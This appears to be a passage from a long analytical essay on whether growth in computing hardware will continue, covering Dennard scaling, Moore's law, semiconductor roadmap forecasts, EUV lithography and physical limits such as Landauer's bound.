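A forecaster who projected the previous decade's growth rate forward in 1975 would have predicted a 38-fold gain by 1985, about four times the actual gain. The same method in 1985 would have predicted a ninefold gain by 1995, when the actual gain was nearly 200 times as large. The statistics clearly show the acceleration after 1985. The slowdown before it is less certain, and Nordhaus could not explain it or date it precisely. This record supports the weak claim, because growth never stopped, but it counts against the strong claim, even though no physical limit intervened.

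Kurzweil reads the same history as a succession of technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. His evidence is a plot of the speed per $1,000 of 49 "famous" calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Choosing famous machines is risky because a machine often becomes famous by being much better than earlier ones, and because ordinary machines and expensive failures are easy to leave out.

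The two records differ most in the early period. Kurzweil's doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950 amounts to a 10,000-fold gain. Nordhaus's fitted trend gives roughly a tenfold gain over the same years, nearly all of it after 1945. A smooth curve through a few points can make a sudden jump look like steady progress, which may explain part of the difference. Neither record is accurate enough before 1945 to show that growth was steady.

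For later years, Nordhaus's record supports the claim that growth in computing continued through several changes of technology. But at least two of the successors were already in use years before the technology they replaced disappeared. The vacuum-tube computers in his data run from 1942 to 1961 and the transistor computers from 1956 to 1979, while microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, begin in 1971. Growth was fastest within the microprocessor era, on what he calls a largely unchanged core architecture, so engineers did not need a new kind of machine to speed up progress.

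Kurzweil also gave an equation for the curve, which makes the strong claim testable:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The equation's exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2022. The equation gives a rise of about 56,000-fold between 2006 and 2022. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the study of computing costs to 2022, and its estimates for graphics processors, the chips that improved fastest in its data, imply a gain of only about 70-fold over those 16 years. The equation therefore overestimated the gain by a factor of about 800. The paper's estimates are for 32-bit arithmetic, and counting the less precise arithmetic that AI uses would narrow the gap, though probably not close it.

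### Dennard scaling and why it ended

Nordhaus wrote in 2007 that the history of computing showed "no slackening of innovation". By then, one of the regularities behind the fast growth in his record had already failed. This was Dennard scaling, which takes its name from Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM. In 1974 he and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers reduce all the dimensions of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. Suppose they make everything 30% smaller, so that each length is 0.7 times what it was:

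1. The area of the transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so about twice as many transistors fit on the same chip.
2. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, falls to 0.7.
3. Engineers lower the voltage to 0.7 as well, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same.
4. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.43 times as fast.

The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and the frequency at which it switches:

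new power / old power = 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49

Each round of shrinking cut the power and area of each transistor by about half. Power per unit of area stayed constant, and so did the heat the chip had to get rid of. Customers got twice as many transistors, all over 40% faster, with no extra cooling.

The third step, lowering the voltage, failed. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should be off, but a small current still leaks through. If engineers lower the supply voltage and leave the threshold where it is, the transistor switches too slowly. If they lower the threshold too, leakage rises exponentially, by roughly a factor of ten for every tenth of a volt. While transistors were large and voltages high, this leakage was too small to matter. By the mid-2000s it wasted so much power and produced so much heat that designers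 could not keep lowering the voltage.

If the voltage is instead held fixed, each transistor uses 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1.0 times as much power as before, so shrinking it saves no power. The chip now has twice as many transistors, so its heat per unit of area doubles. Even if engineers don't raise the clock speed, the heat rises by more than 40% with each round of shrinking. Intel cancelled two planned processors in 2004 because of this problem, and forecasts of much higher clock speeds proved wrong.

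Transistors kept shrinking. For thirty years their number and speed had risen together, so a forecaster could have used either as a stand-in for computing performance. The two trends separated when voltages stopped falling, because more transistors required finer printing, while faster ones at constant power also required lower voltages. The long correlation between the trends did not show that they would stay together after that.

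### The slowdown in single processors and energy efficiency

The computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, whose textbook is the usual source for single-processor performance, estimate that it grew by about 52% a year from 1986 to 2003. Growth then slowed to about 23% a year until 2011, about 12% until 2015 and only about 3.5% after that. Performance doubles every 1.7 years at the first of these rates and every 20 years at the last. A forecaster in 2003 who extended the trend of the previous 17 years would have predicted a 66-fold increase over the next ten years, about ten times the actual increase.

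Energy efficiency slowed less sharply. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, reported with several colleagues that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. A straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for over 98% of the variation in their data. In 2016 Koomey and the chip engineer Samuel Naffziger looked at the data again and found that since 2000 the doubling time had been about 2.6 years. Over ten years the two rates give very different results:

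2^(10/1.57) = 83-fold, compared with 2^(10/2.6) = 14-fold

A ten-year forecast that assumed the old rate would be nearly six times too high. Growth slowed in 2000, but ten years later a single trend still fitted the whole record very well, because half a century of growth covers such a wide range that a change in the last few years hardly affects the fit. A good fit over a long period is therefore weak evidence that the most recent rate equals the average one.

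Some products did better than the trend. The chip maker AMD reported that the efficiency of its laptop processors rose 31.7-fold between 2014 and 2020, doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey checked the data and confirmed that the company had beaten its target. Laptops spend much of their time idle, so designers can save energy by cutting what a processor uses while it waits. These savings extend battery life but do much less for a data centre that keeps its chips busy all day.

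### Many processors instead of one fast one

When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers used the extra transistors for more processors, or cores, on each chip. Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much this helps. If a share p of a program can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, then n cores speed the program up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

A program that is 90% parallel runs 6.4 times as fast on 16 cores as on one, and 8.8 times as fast on 64. It can never run more than 10 times as fast, because the sequential 10% takes the same time however many cores there are. This limit hardly affects a company that runs thousands of unrelated tasks, because it can keep all its cores busy.

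Coyle and Hampton measured both kinds of use. They matched SPEC results for ordinary processors (CPUs), mostly in high-end servers, with chip prices. SPEC reports a speed score, based on how long a machine takes to finish one task, and a rate score, based on how many tasks it can finish in a given time. Integer tests resemble office and database work, and floating-point tests resemble scientific calculation. Coyle and Hampton give rates of change as differences in base-10 logarithms, so a printed 10% fall in cost is a fall of about 21%. The table converts their estimates into doubling times, assuming they used the same logarithm for graphics processors.

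| Computation per inflation-adjusted dollar | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, many integer tasks | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| CPU, one integer task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years |
| CPU, many floating-point tasks | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| CPU, one floating-point task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | cost rose |
| Graphics processor, 32-bit | no data | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.7 years |

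The figure of 12.5 years is too uncertain to distinguish from no improvement. Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in the cost of computation slowed in the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Their rate scores fit this conclusion, improving at about the old pace until 2015, but their cost estimates show the fall slowing significantly after 2005 in three of the four CPU series. Factors other than engineering, including demand for AI hardware and the pandemic chip shortages, may also have affected the last period.

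Graphics processors (GPUs) are an example of the kind of surprise optimists have in mind. Engineers designed them to draw images for games and video, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Training a neural network requires much the same thing, and from about 2010 researchers increasingly used GPUs for it. Google went further with its Tensor Processing Unit, an AI accelerator, which is a chip designed specifically for the matrix arithmetic of machine learning. A sceptic in 2004 who expected computation to stop getting cheaper once clock speeds stopped rising would have been wrong, and would have overlooked a product that was already widely sold.

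But the new source of growth did not restore the old rate. GPU computation per dollar doubled every 2.1 years between 2006 and 2015, while Nordhaus found a doubling time of 1.1 years for computers in general between 1995 and 2006. GPU growth then slowed further. Only some users benefited, because a program that works through one long sequence of dependent steps runs no faster on a GPU.

More recent figures for AI chips show faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and Rahman estimates that energy efficiency doubles about every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues' trends for Nvidia's data-centre chips give similar results. Dividing their trend in 16-bit performance by their trends in price and power shows performance per dollar doubling about every 2.0 years and performance per watt about every 1.6 years.

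Epoch AI weights chips by how much buyers spend on them, and AI chips benefit from low-precision arithmetic, whereas Coyle and Hampton counted 32-bit operations on a wide range of graphics cards. These numbers therefore do not prove that GPUs sped up again after 2022. It is safer to conclude that AI hardware now improves quickly for AI work, though its doubling time is still nearly twice the 0.9 years that Kurzweil's equation gives for the early 2020s.

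Outsiders find it harder to establish whether the underlying transistors are also getting cheaper. Manufacturers quote transistor density for different mixtures of circuits, and they seldom disclose their cost of making a finished wafer, the disc of silicon from which they cut chips. Performance per dollar can rise while the cost per transistor stays the same, for instance if designers devote more of the chip to the arithmetic that customers want.

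### Did Moore's law keep its meaning?

Components per chip seem to be the exception among these records, since people often say that Moore's law held for decades. The management scholar Ethan Mollick argued in 2006 that the law looked so accurate partly because people kept revising it. In his view, it was a series of different laws, each suited to the industry of its time.

Moore's 1965 article was about economics. He drew a line through five points, each showing the number of components per chip that made the cost per component lowest, and predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975. That forecast did well. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to about two years, partly because he knew of a new kind of memory chip whose components were packed so tightly that clever design could add little more. He expected the slowdown to arrive by about 1980, but it came almost at once because the new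 memory chips were sensitive to natural background radiation and failed. Moore's predicted component counts were too high, but he was right about the new doubling time, which is what people later remembered.

The choice of data also helped make the growth look unbroken. Moore's graph of 1975 has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained a few years later that it was hard to find products from those years that came near the limit of what factories could make. Leaving those years out was reasonable, since he wanted to show that limit. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with him, reprinted the graph in *Science* and *Scientific American* as a plot of circuit complexity over time. Readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth, although the chips on sale in the late 1960s had fallen below the line.

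After that the law came to refer mainly to memory chips, and later to processors and even to their speed. Mollick gathered data on 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that transistor density doubled about every 26 months. Popular accounts usually gave 18 months, but nobody he asked could trace where that figure came from. The law is hard to refute if it can mean doubling every 12, 18 or 26 months, since over ten years those rates give growth by factors of 1,024, about 100 and about 25.

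Mollick accepted that the pace was steady for almost two decades from the late 1970s, and he attributed this largely to competition from Japan. When American firms delayed their 64-kilobit memory chips to try out advanced methods, Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Before then, a delay at a few American companies could hold up a whole generation of chips. Afterwards, firms lost customers if they were late or tried to move too far ahead. If he is right, the steady rate depended on several rivals making nearly identical products, so there is less reason to expect a steady rate where one or two companies dominate.

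One reply to Mollick is that users care about computation rather than components, so as long as computation keeps getting cheaper, a change in the industry's slogan makes no difference to them. Nordhaus's record supports this reply up to 2006. Computation was already getting cheaper quickly twenty years before Moore wrote his article, and from 1982 to 2001 performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law suggests. Nordhaus changed his measures as computers changed, but his test with simple arithmetic suggests that this did not inflate the result.

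The reply is weaker for the period after 2005, because different kinds of computation now improve at very different rates. Coyle and Hampton tried to combine CPUs and GPUs in a single index and had to guess how much of the world's computing ran on each. If GPUs had 1% of the total in 2006 and their share grew by 10% a year, computation per dollar doubled only about every 16 years between 2015 and 2022. If the share grew by 30% a year, it doubled every 3.6 years. With the shares found in the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, it doubled about every five years. Giving more weight to GPUs is justified for users who have moved their work to them, but for other users it replaces a measure that has slowed with one that is still growing, as Mollick described.

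## Predicted limits to chip technology and what happened

Engineers have been predicting the end of this growth for about as long as it has lasted. The optimists' argument relies on those predictions having usually failed, so it matters how often they failed and why. Moore is a useful source because he went through several of his own mistakes in a February 2003 talk to chip designers.

### Moore's errors about the smallest features

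Chip makers print circuits by lithography, shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The exposed pattern guides the later steps that build transistors and wires. Moore (2003), in *Keynote Transcript*, recalled thinking that printed features would never get much smaller than one micron, a thousandth of a millimetre. That is a couple of wavelengths of visible light, and it is hard to form an image of anything smaller than the wavelength. When the industry moved to ultraviolet light, he lowered his predicted limit to a quarter of a micron, or 250 nanometres.

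By the time of the talk, factories were mass-producing 90-nanometre chips. Moore also described engineers doing something he would once have thought impossible, printing 50-nanometre lines using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, about four times the width of the lines.

The standard formula for the resolution of lithography helps to explain his mistake. The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern:

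smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and in air it cannot exceed 1. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask and the film, and can't go below 0.25 for a dense pattern printed in one exposure. With blue light of 436 nanometres, an NA of 0.35 and a k₁ of 0.8, which are reasonable values for early equipment, the formula gives almost exactly one micron. With 193 nanometres, an NA of 0.93 and a k₁ of 0.25, it gives 52 nanometres. Moore's limit was about right for the machines he knew, but engineers changed all three quantities by using lasers with shorter wavelengths, building better lenses, and developing films that turned a blurred, low-contrast image into a sharp line.

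Moore's error about insulators was different. He misunderstood a process the industry was already using, so the industry needed no new invention to get past the limit he predicted. A thin insulating layer separates a transistor's control terminal, the gate, from the silicon beneath it. Around 1968, when he helped found Intel, Moore calculated that layers thinner than about 100 nanometres would fail. He assumed that atoms settled at random, which would leave weak spots in a very thin layer. But the layer forms by a chemical reaction between oxygen and silicon, which keeps it even, and by 2003 it was only a couple of nanometres thick.

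Some expectations about cost were also wrong. In about 1960, Western Electric estimated that a transistor might eventually cost about 60 cents to make. By 2003 the average price was about 0.2 millionths of a dollar, or about one three-millionth of that estimate. Moore had thought a million-dollar lithography machine would be too expensive for the industry. By 2003 the industry was paying over ten million dollars for one, because the machines had become productive enough to justify the price.

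These cases support the weak claim. Several times, an expert saw no way past a limit and was wrong, sometimes because he had treated the current technique as the only one. The cases do not show that progress kept its pace, and they come from a retired founder's recollections, which are not a random sample of predictions.

### The red brick wall

Industry roadmaps are better evidence because their contributors wrote down the obstacles in advance. US chip companies began publishing them in 1992, and the roadmaps later became international. For the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS, 2001), 839 experts worked out what the industry would have to achieve over the next 15 years to keep up with Moore's law and related trends. They coloured each requirement white if manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody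 knew of a solution that would work in a factory. People called the red areas the "Red Brick Wall".

A red cell in the ITRS could mean one of two things. In some cases, the contributors expected the industry to reach the value eventually, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any proposed method. In others, they thought nobody would ever reach it, either because a different approach would make it unnecessary or because progress would end. The roadmap's definitions therefore allowed for the weak claim.

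In 1999 the contributors warned that the wall might block further shrinking by 2005, at a feature size of 100 nanometres. Two years later they brought the date forward from 2005 to 2003, because companies were shrinking their chips faster than planned. In February 2003 Moore reported that 90-nanometre chips were already in production, so the industry had passed the wall in the earliest year predicted for it. A trade report, Solid State Technology's *Executive Millennium Report* (2000), had pointed out that earlier editions also contained red boxes, but further in the future.

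The individual items did less well. According to an account on Design & Reuse, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments said before the 2001 edition came out that the industry had solved a few of the 1999 red items, but that most remained and contributors had postponed some by a year or more. The table compares some of the 2001 edition's requirements, not all of them red, with what happened.

| Requirement | Expected in 2001 | What happened |
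|---|---|---|
| New gate insulator | about 2005, in low-power chips first | 2007, in Intel's main processors |
| Transistors with a raised fin of silicon | about 2007 | production from 2011 |
| Memory chips with a 22-nanometre half-pitch | 2016 | reached by about 2015 |
| Gates 9 nanometres long | 2016 | gates still about 20 nanometres long |
| Processor supply voltage of 0.4 volts | 2016 | about 1 volt at full speed |

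The gate insulator was a real obstacle, but engineers overcame it. When silicon dioxide is only about a nanometre thick, electrons leak through it by quantum tunnelling. According to Semiconductor Digest, the red box for this item began in 2005. Engineers switched to a material with a higher dielectric constant ("high-k"), which lets a thicker layer have the same electrical effect as a thin layer of silicon dioxide. Work on such materials began in the mid-1990s, and Intel sold chips that used them in 2007, about 12 years later. The problem was easy to foresee and the general answer was known, but engineers had to try many materials to find one that worked.

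The insulator between a chip's wires needs a low dielectric constant, and the target set in 1999 was below 1.5 by 2008. In 2001 the contributors relaxed the targets, partly because better circuit design could make up for a poorer material. The industry never came close to the original figure in ordinary production, but chips kept improving without it. Nobody reached the 9-nanometre gate either, and it also turned out not to be necessary. Manufacturers put more transistors on a chip by packing them closer together and changing their shape, while the gates shrank slowly.

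In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, defines a red brick differently, as something that requires billions of dollars of research. His definition reflects the contributors' aim of directing money to the obstacles. If the money then removed an obstacle, the warning would look like a failed prediction, but it would be a mistake to count it as evidence that experts are too gloomy, because the warning may have helped to prevent the outcome it described.

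Doering (2004) argued in *Future Prospects for Moore's Law* that progress was more likely to slow because solutions cost too much than because none existed, and that practical limits are not "sharp cliffs". He gave the example of memory chips, which had already reached one limit. The number of bits per chip used to double every 18 months, with about half of the gain coming from smaller cells and half from larger chips. Once chips stopped getting larger, smaller cells had to supply all of the gain. Cells shrank faster than before, but not fast enough to make up the whole loss, so the doubling time lengthened to two years.

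### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The 2001 edition listed candidate methods for printing each future generation of chips. For the 65-nanometre generation, due in 2007, it listed light of 157 nanometres, extreme ultraviolet light and several methods that used electrons or ions. It did not list 193-nanometre light for any generation after 2004. In 2000, Bill Arnold, chief scientist of ASM Lithography (now ASML), told Solid State Technology that the limit of optical lithography lay between 70 and 50 nanometres, though he thought 35 was "not inconceivable". His company expected to have its first 157-nanometre machines in factories in 2003.

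The industry gave up on 157-nanometre light and never mass-produced chips with the electron or ion methods. It kept 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer. This technique, immersion lithography, raises the highest practical NA from 0.93 to 1.35, so the formula gives a smallest half-pitch of 36 nanometres instead of 52. To print finer patterns, manufacturers split a dense pattern into several passes, each with lines far enough apart for the light to resolve. Together these methods were enough until after 2016, which covers every generation in the roadmap's table.

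Reasoning by elimination from the roadmap's list would therefore have failed in 2001. The candidates for 2007 had real faults, but the list was incomplete. The engineer Burn Lin had discussed immersion in the 1980s, so the experts had overlooked an old method rather than failed to foresee a discovery.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography has the opposite history, because people understood the mechanism long before they could make it work. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented images made with EUV radiation, and many in his audience did not believe him. The industry later settled on a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of 193 nanometres. Glass and even air absorb this radiation, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Moore described mirrors with about 88 layers, more accurately shaped than those of the Hubble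 telescope. He showed a prototype in California that could already print 50-nanometre lines, and the roadmap listed EUV as a candidate for 2007.

Making enough light took much longer. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the radiation, so after ten mirrors less than 3% is left (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028). A machine needs a very powerful source to expose wafers quickly enough to be worth using. Engineers make the light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second. Around 2010 the sources in trial machines produced about 10 watts, but factories needed about 250. ASML didn't demonstrate that until 2017. Volume production of processors with EUV began in 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita's presentation and 12 years after the roadmap's first date.

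So an informed person in 2001 could name the method that would eventually print the finest circuits, but not when it would be ready or what the industry would use in the meantime. Knowing of a method makes some further growth more likely, as section 2's calculation assumed, but it is poor evidence of how fast that growth will be. A method can also lead to further improvements once it works. ASML has since raised the numerical aperture (NA) of its EUV machines from 0.33 to 0.55, which lowers the theoretical minimum half-pitch from about 10 nanometres to 6. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Intel received the first of these machines at a reported price of $275 million.

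### Clock speeds that never arrived

Experts have also predicted progress that did not happen. In the 2001 roadmap table that Kahng reproduced, processor clocks rise from 1.7 gigahertz (billions of cycles per second) in 2001 to 6.7 in 2007, 11.5 in 2010 and 28.8 in 2016. Desktop processors in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz and IBM's mainframe processors at about 5, so the forecast for that year was roughly six or seven times too high. In 2024, the fastest desktop chips reached a little over 6 gigahertz in short bursts, which is still less than the forecast for 2007.

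Companies made similar forecasts. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel told a conference of chip designers that processors might run at 30 gigahertz by 2010, but he warned that their heat would become unmanageable if existing trends continued. Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz in time, but the fastest Pentium 4 it sold ran at 3.8 gigahertz.

The roadmap's contributors had noticed that one source of growth was running out. Until then, clock speed had doubled with each generation of chips. Smaller transistors raised it by a factor of about 1.4, and designers gained another factor of 1.4 by splitting the work into shorter steps, so that less had to be done in each cycle. Kahng explains that the steps could not get much shorter because every step has a fixed overhead. His group therefore stopped assuming that clock speed would double with each generation and projected that it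 would rise mainly with transistor speed.

That correction was in the right direction but too small, because the contributors had not allowed for heat. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a review of successive roadmaps, notes that they first listed the maximum power a chip can use as a reason for slower clocks in 2007. In that edition they cut their forecast of long-term growth in clock speed from about 17% a year to 8%, starting from 4.7 gigahertz. Even at 8% a year, clock speeds would have reached 9.4 gigahertz by 2016, about twice the actual figure.

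It's hard to explain this as simple ignorance, because Dennard and his colleagues had mentioned the leakage problem in their original 1974 paper. A 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi even concluded that leakage would stay relatively unproblematic until 2004, close to when clock speeds stalled. Designers had earlier moved to CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all chips today, because older circuits used too much power. In a textbook the review also quotes, Jan Rabaey wrote that power was becoming a problem for CMOS too, and that this time "there does not seem to be a new technology around the corner". The sentence was in both the 1995 and 2003 editions, and Rabaey was right to worry.

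The roadmap's numbers may have been targets rather than forecasts. The ITRS warns readers not to treat every number as sure to happen. When the review's author asked Dennard whether the contributors had been too hopeful or had just set ambitious goals, he said he could not comment, but that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game". A company may sensibly aim for a speed it will probably miss if falling behind a rival would be worse. But numbers chosen this way are unsuitable for anyone outside the industry who wants to know what will probably happen.

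Moore made the same mistake in his 2003 talk. He said that processor performance, which had doubled about every 20 months, showed no sign of slowing and had if anything sped up. He then warned that power was becoming a problem. His guess about voltage was much better than the roadmap's. He suspected that chips could not go far below one volt, but added, "I sure have been wrong on a lot of these other things". The one-volt limit roughly held for processors at full speed, while the roadmap's 0.4 volts never became normal.

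### Was 28 nanometres the last size to cut costs?

In the 2010s the argument moved from whether transistors could shrink to whether shrinking them still saved money. Or-Bach (2014), in *28 nm*, claimed that the 28-nanometre generation was the last that would make transistors cheaper, although manufacturers could still fit more of them on a chip. Or-Bach (2016), in *28nm Was Last Node of Moore's Law*, said that a slide from Samsung had confirmed this. His colleague Sekar (2016), in *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, cited a table by the consultancy IBS in support. Both worked for MonolithIC 3D, which promoted stacking circuits in layers as an alternative to shrinking them, so they had an interest in the conclusion and the claim needs a separate test.

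Any test has to use cost estimates. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated what manufacturers charged for a finished wafer in 2020. The table shows their estimated prices divided by the number of transistors that would fit on a wafer at the density of a large Nvidia chip of each generation. These figures leave out defects, wasted space at the wafer's edge and the cost of design.

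| Process | Nvidia chip | Transistors per mm² | Price of a wafer | Silicon cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | GM200, 2015 | 13 million | $2,900 | $3.10 |
| 16 nm | GP100, 2016 | 25 million | $4,000 | $2.30 |
| 7 nm | GA100, 2020 | 66 million | $9,300 | $2.00 |
| 5 nm family | GH100, 2022 | 98 million | $17,000 | $2.40 |

On these figures the claim was literally false, because transistors were about a third cheaper at 7 nanometres than at 28. But the fall was small. The National Academies reported a projection, based on the 1999 roadmap, in which the cost per transistor fell about 18% a year until 2014. At that rate it would have dropped by 75% in the roughly seven years between the start of production at 28 nanometres and at 7. The cost per transistor seems to have risen again at 5 nanometres, although the price in the table dates from when that process was new,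 and such prices often fall later.

Or-Bach was also closer to the truth for some customers than for others. A new design for a very small process can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that sells tens of millions of chips can spread that cost across them, but for a product that sells in small numbers it may outweigh any saving on silicon. Doering had already written in 2004 that development costs would probably become a bigger obstacle than manufacturing costs.

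So the prediction was wrong about the last generation but right that the steep fall in costs was ending. People can call it another failed prediction or a success, depending on which part they test. In September 2022, according to The Chip Letter, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared Moore's law dead, while Gelsinger, who by then ran Intel, called it "alive and well". Nvidia buys its chips from other manufacturers and had reason to blame them for rising prices, and Intel was trying to regain its lead in manufacturing.

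### Which predictions people remember

Failed predictions of the end of Moore's law are better remembered than correct ones, because people like stories in which engineers do what an expert called impossible. Engineers at chip companies joke about these failures. Mark Bohr of Intel said that the end of Moore's law "is always 10 years away", and that it still was. Few people outside the field remember a 1995 paper's correct prediction that leakage would be manageable until 2004, and people rarely tell stories about chip size, which stopped growing, much as one would expect.

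The people who tell these stories are also a selected group, because they come from an industry that succeeded. That success let Moore joke about his mistakes. If lithography had stopped at a quarter of a micron, he would have had no reason to joke about his earlier prediction of one micron, and textbooks would now present his second prediction as a physical fact. Moore's colleagues could tell fewer such stories about the new memory chips that spoiled his 1975 forecast, because the technology failed and people lost interest in it.

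As a made-up example, suppose that experts predict 100 limits, of which 60 predictions fail and 40 come true, and that people retell half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. Listeners will hear of 30 failures and four successes, and conclude that such predictions are wrong 88% of the time instead of 60%. The weak claim still holds after correcting for this, because it requires only a fair number of failures. But a person who relies on the stories to dismiss every new warning is overconfident.

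A fairer method would be to take every red cell in one old roadmap and record what happened to it. This section covers too few predictions for that, and most were included because somebody had written about them. Even so, they show that the same experts erred in both directions. They were too pessimistic about 193-nanometre light, too optimistic about EUV and far too optimistic about clock speed and voltage. They tended to underestimate both what engineers could do with a technique already in use and how long a new one would take.

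### Limits derived from physics

Some limits do not depend on whether anyone can think of the next technique. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the best known in 1961. To erase a bit, a computer has to put a memory that could be in either of two states into one particular state. This lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, in the form of heat:

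minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, about 300 kelvin. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip from 2025, performs at most about 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and uses up to 1,400 watts, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. If each operation erased only one bit, the chip would use 33 million times the minimum energy, which leaves room for 25 doublings of energy efficiency. Real operations erase many more bits. If we assume 100 bits per operation, about 18 doublings remain.

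Ordinary transistors will meet other obstacles long before that. They need much more energy than the bound to switch without errors from random thermal noise, and charging the wires between them also takes a lot of energy. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated how energy-efficient CMOS processors could become. They added up the energy lost to switching transistors, charging wires and leakage, using Landauer's principle, published estimates of the energy real devices need, and data on existing chips. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency they gave for chips of the time, with a range of roughly 50 to 1,000 times.

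Two hundred-fold is 7.6 doublings, but that starting point was an estimate, because the leading AI chips of 2023 had no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. The estimate seems to have overstated their efficiency. Blackwell Ultra performs about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule at its advertised peak, 440 times below the central estimate of the limit. Reaching the limit would therefore take nearly nine doublings, with a range of about seven to eleven. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every two years, as Rahman estimates for leading AI chips, CMOS would reach the limit in 14 to 22 years, or around 2040 to 2047.

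Epoch AI's model of graphics processors gives a much earlier date. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted the model to 1,948 processors from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the growth in performance. Assuming that transistors could not shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom, they predicted that growth would stop between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second for one processor.

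Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card from 2025, performs about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second, just past the lower end of the predicted range. The upper end is 3.3 doublings away. At the doubling time of 1.67 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 32-bit operations on Nvidia's data-centre chips, reaching it would take until about 2030. The prediction depends on the relationship between transistors, cores and performance staying as it was, and it covers neither low-precision arithmetic nor the price of a chip. AI developers mostly care about those, so the performance they need may keep improving even if 32-bit performance levels off. Manufacturers can also join several pieces of silicon in one package, which raises the performance of a "processor" without improving any transistor.

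| Limit | What it applies to | Room left above chips of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 52-nanometre half-pitch | one exposure with 193-nanometre light in air | none: other techniques passed it |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | 32-bit speed of one graphics processor | up to 3.3 doublings |
| Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | energy efficiency of CMOS chips | about 7 to 11 doublings |
| Landauer's bound | all computing that erases bits, at room temperature | about 18 doublings, if an operation erases 100 bits |

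The first row describes a limit on one technique. Moore's failed predictions were of this type, and they give good reason to doubt that such a limit will stop an industry. They give much less reason to doubt that a limit on a whole class of devices will, because the industry would have to replace CMOS itself, and a new lens or material wouldn't be enough. Moore thought a sudden replacement was unlikely, since a successor would have to match in one step what semiconductor companies had built up with over $100 billion of research.

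Even Landauer's bound might be avoided, because it applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which can run each step backwards and recover most of the energy, would in principle erase almost nothing. In January 2025 IEEE Spectrum reported on Vaire Computing, a start-up trying to build such chips. One of its scientists, Michael Frank, thinks they could eventually be up to 4,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional ones, or 12 doublings. This is a hope held by people developing the technology, and no working product supports it yet. Reversible circuits also have to run slowly to save energy, so they need more silicon for the same amount of work.

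These limits don't determine how fast the industry will approach them. Nine doublings take 18 years at two years each and 36 at four, and the industry could stop halfway because the next step costs too much. Something like this happened with clock speed. In 2001 the roadmap gave the delay of a single transistor as 1.6 trillionths of a second, which corresponds to over 600 gigahertz, but processors stalled at about 4 gigahertz because nobody could cheaply remove the heat.

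## Where past hardware gains came from

A forecaster who knows only the physical limits can't say how fast the industry will approach them. One who also knows how much each source contributed to past growth can subtract a source that is running out and calculate the rate the others would give. Moore did this in 1975, whereas his 1965 forecast looks much more like simple extrapolation.

### Moore's forecast of 1965

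The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that Moore first drew his five-point line in an internal paper at Fairchild Semiconductor. The line started with a single transistor in 1959. In the published version, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore wrote that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip, so his forecast of 65,000 for 1975 needed about ten more annual doublings.

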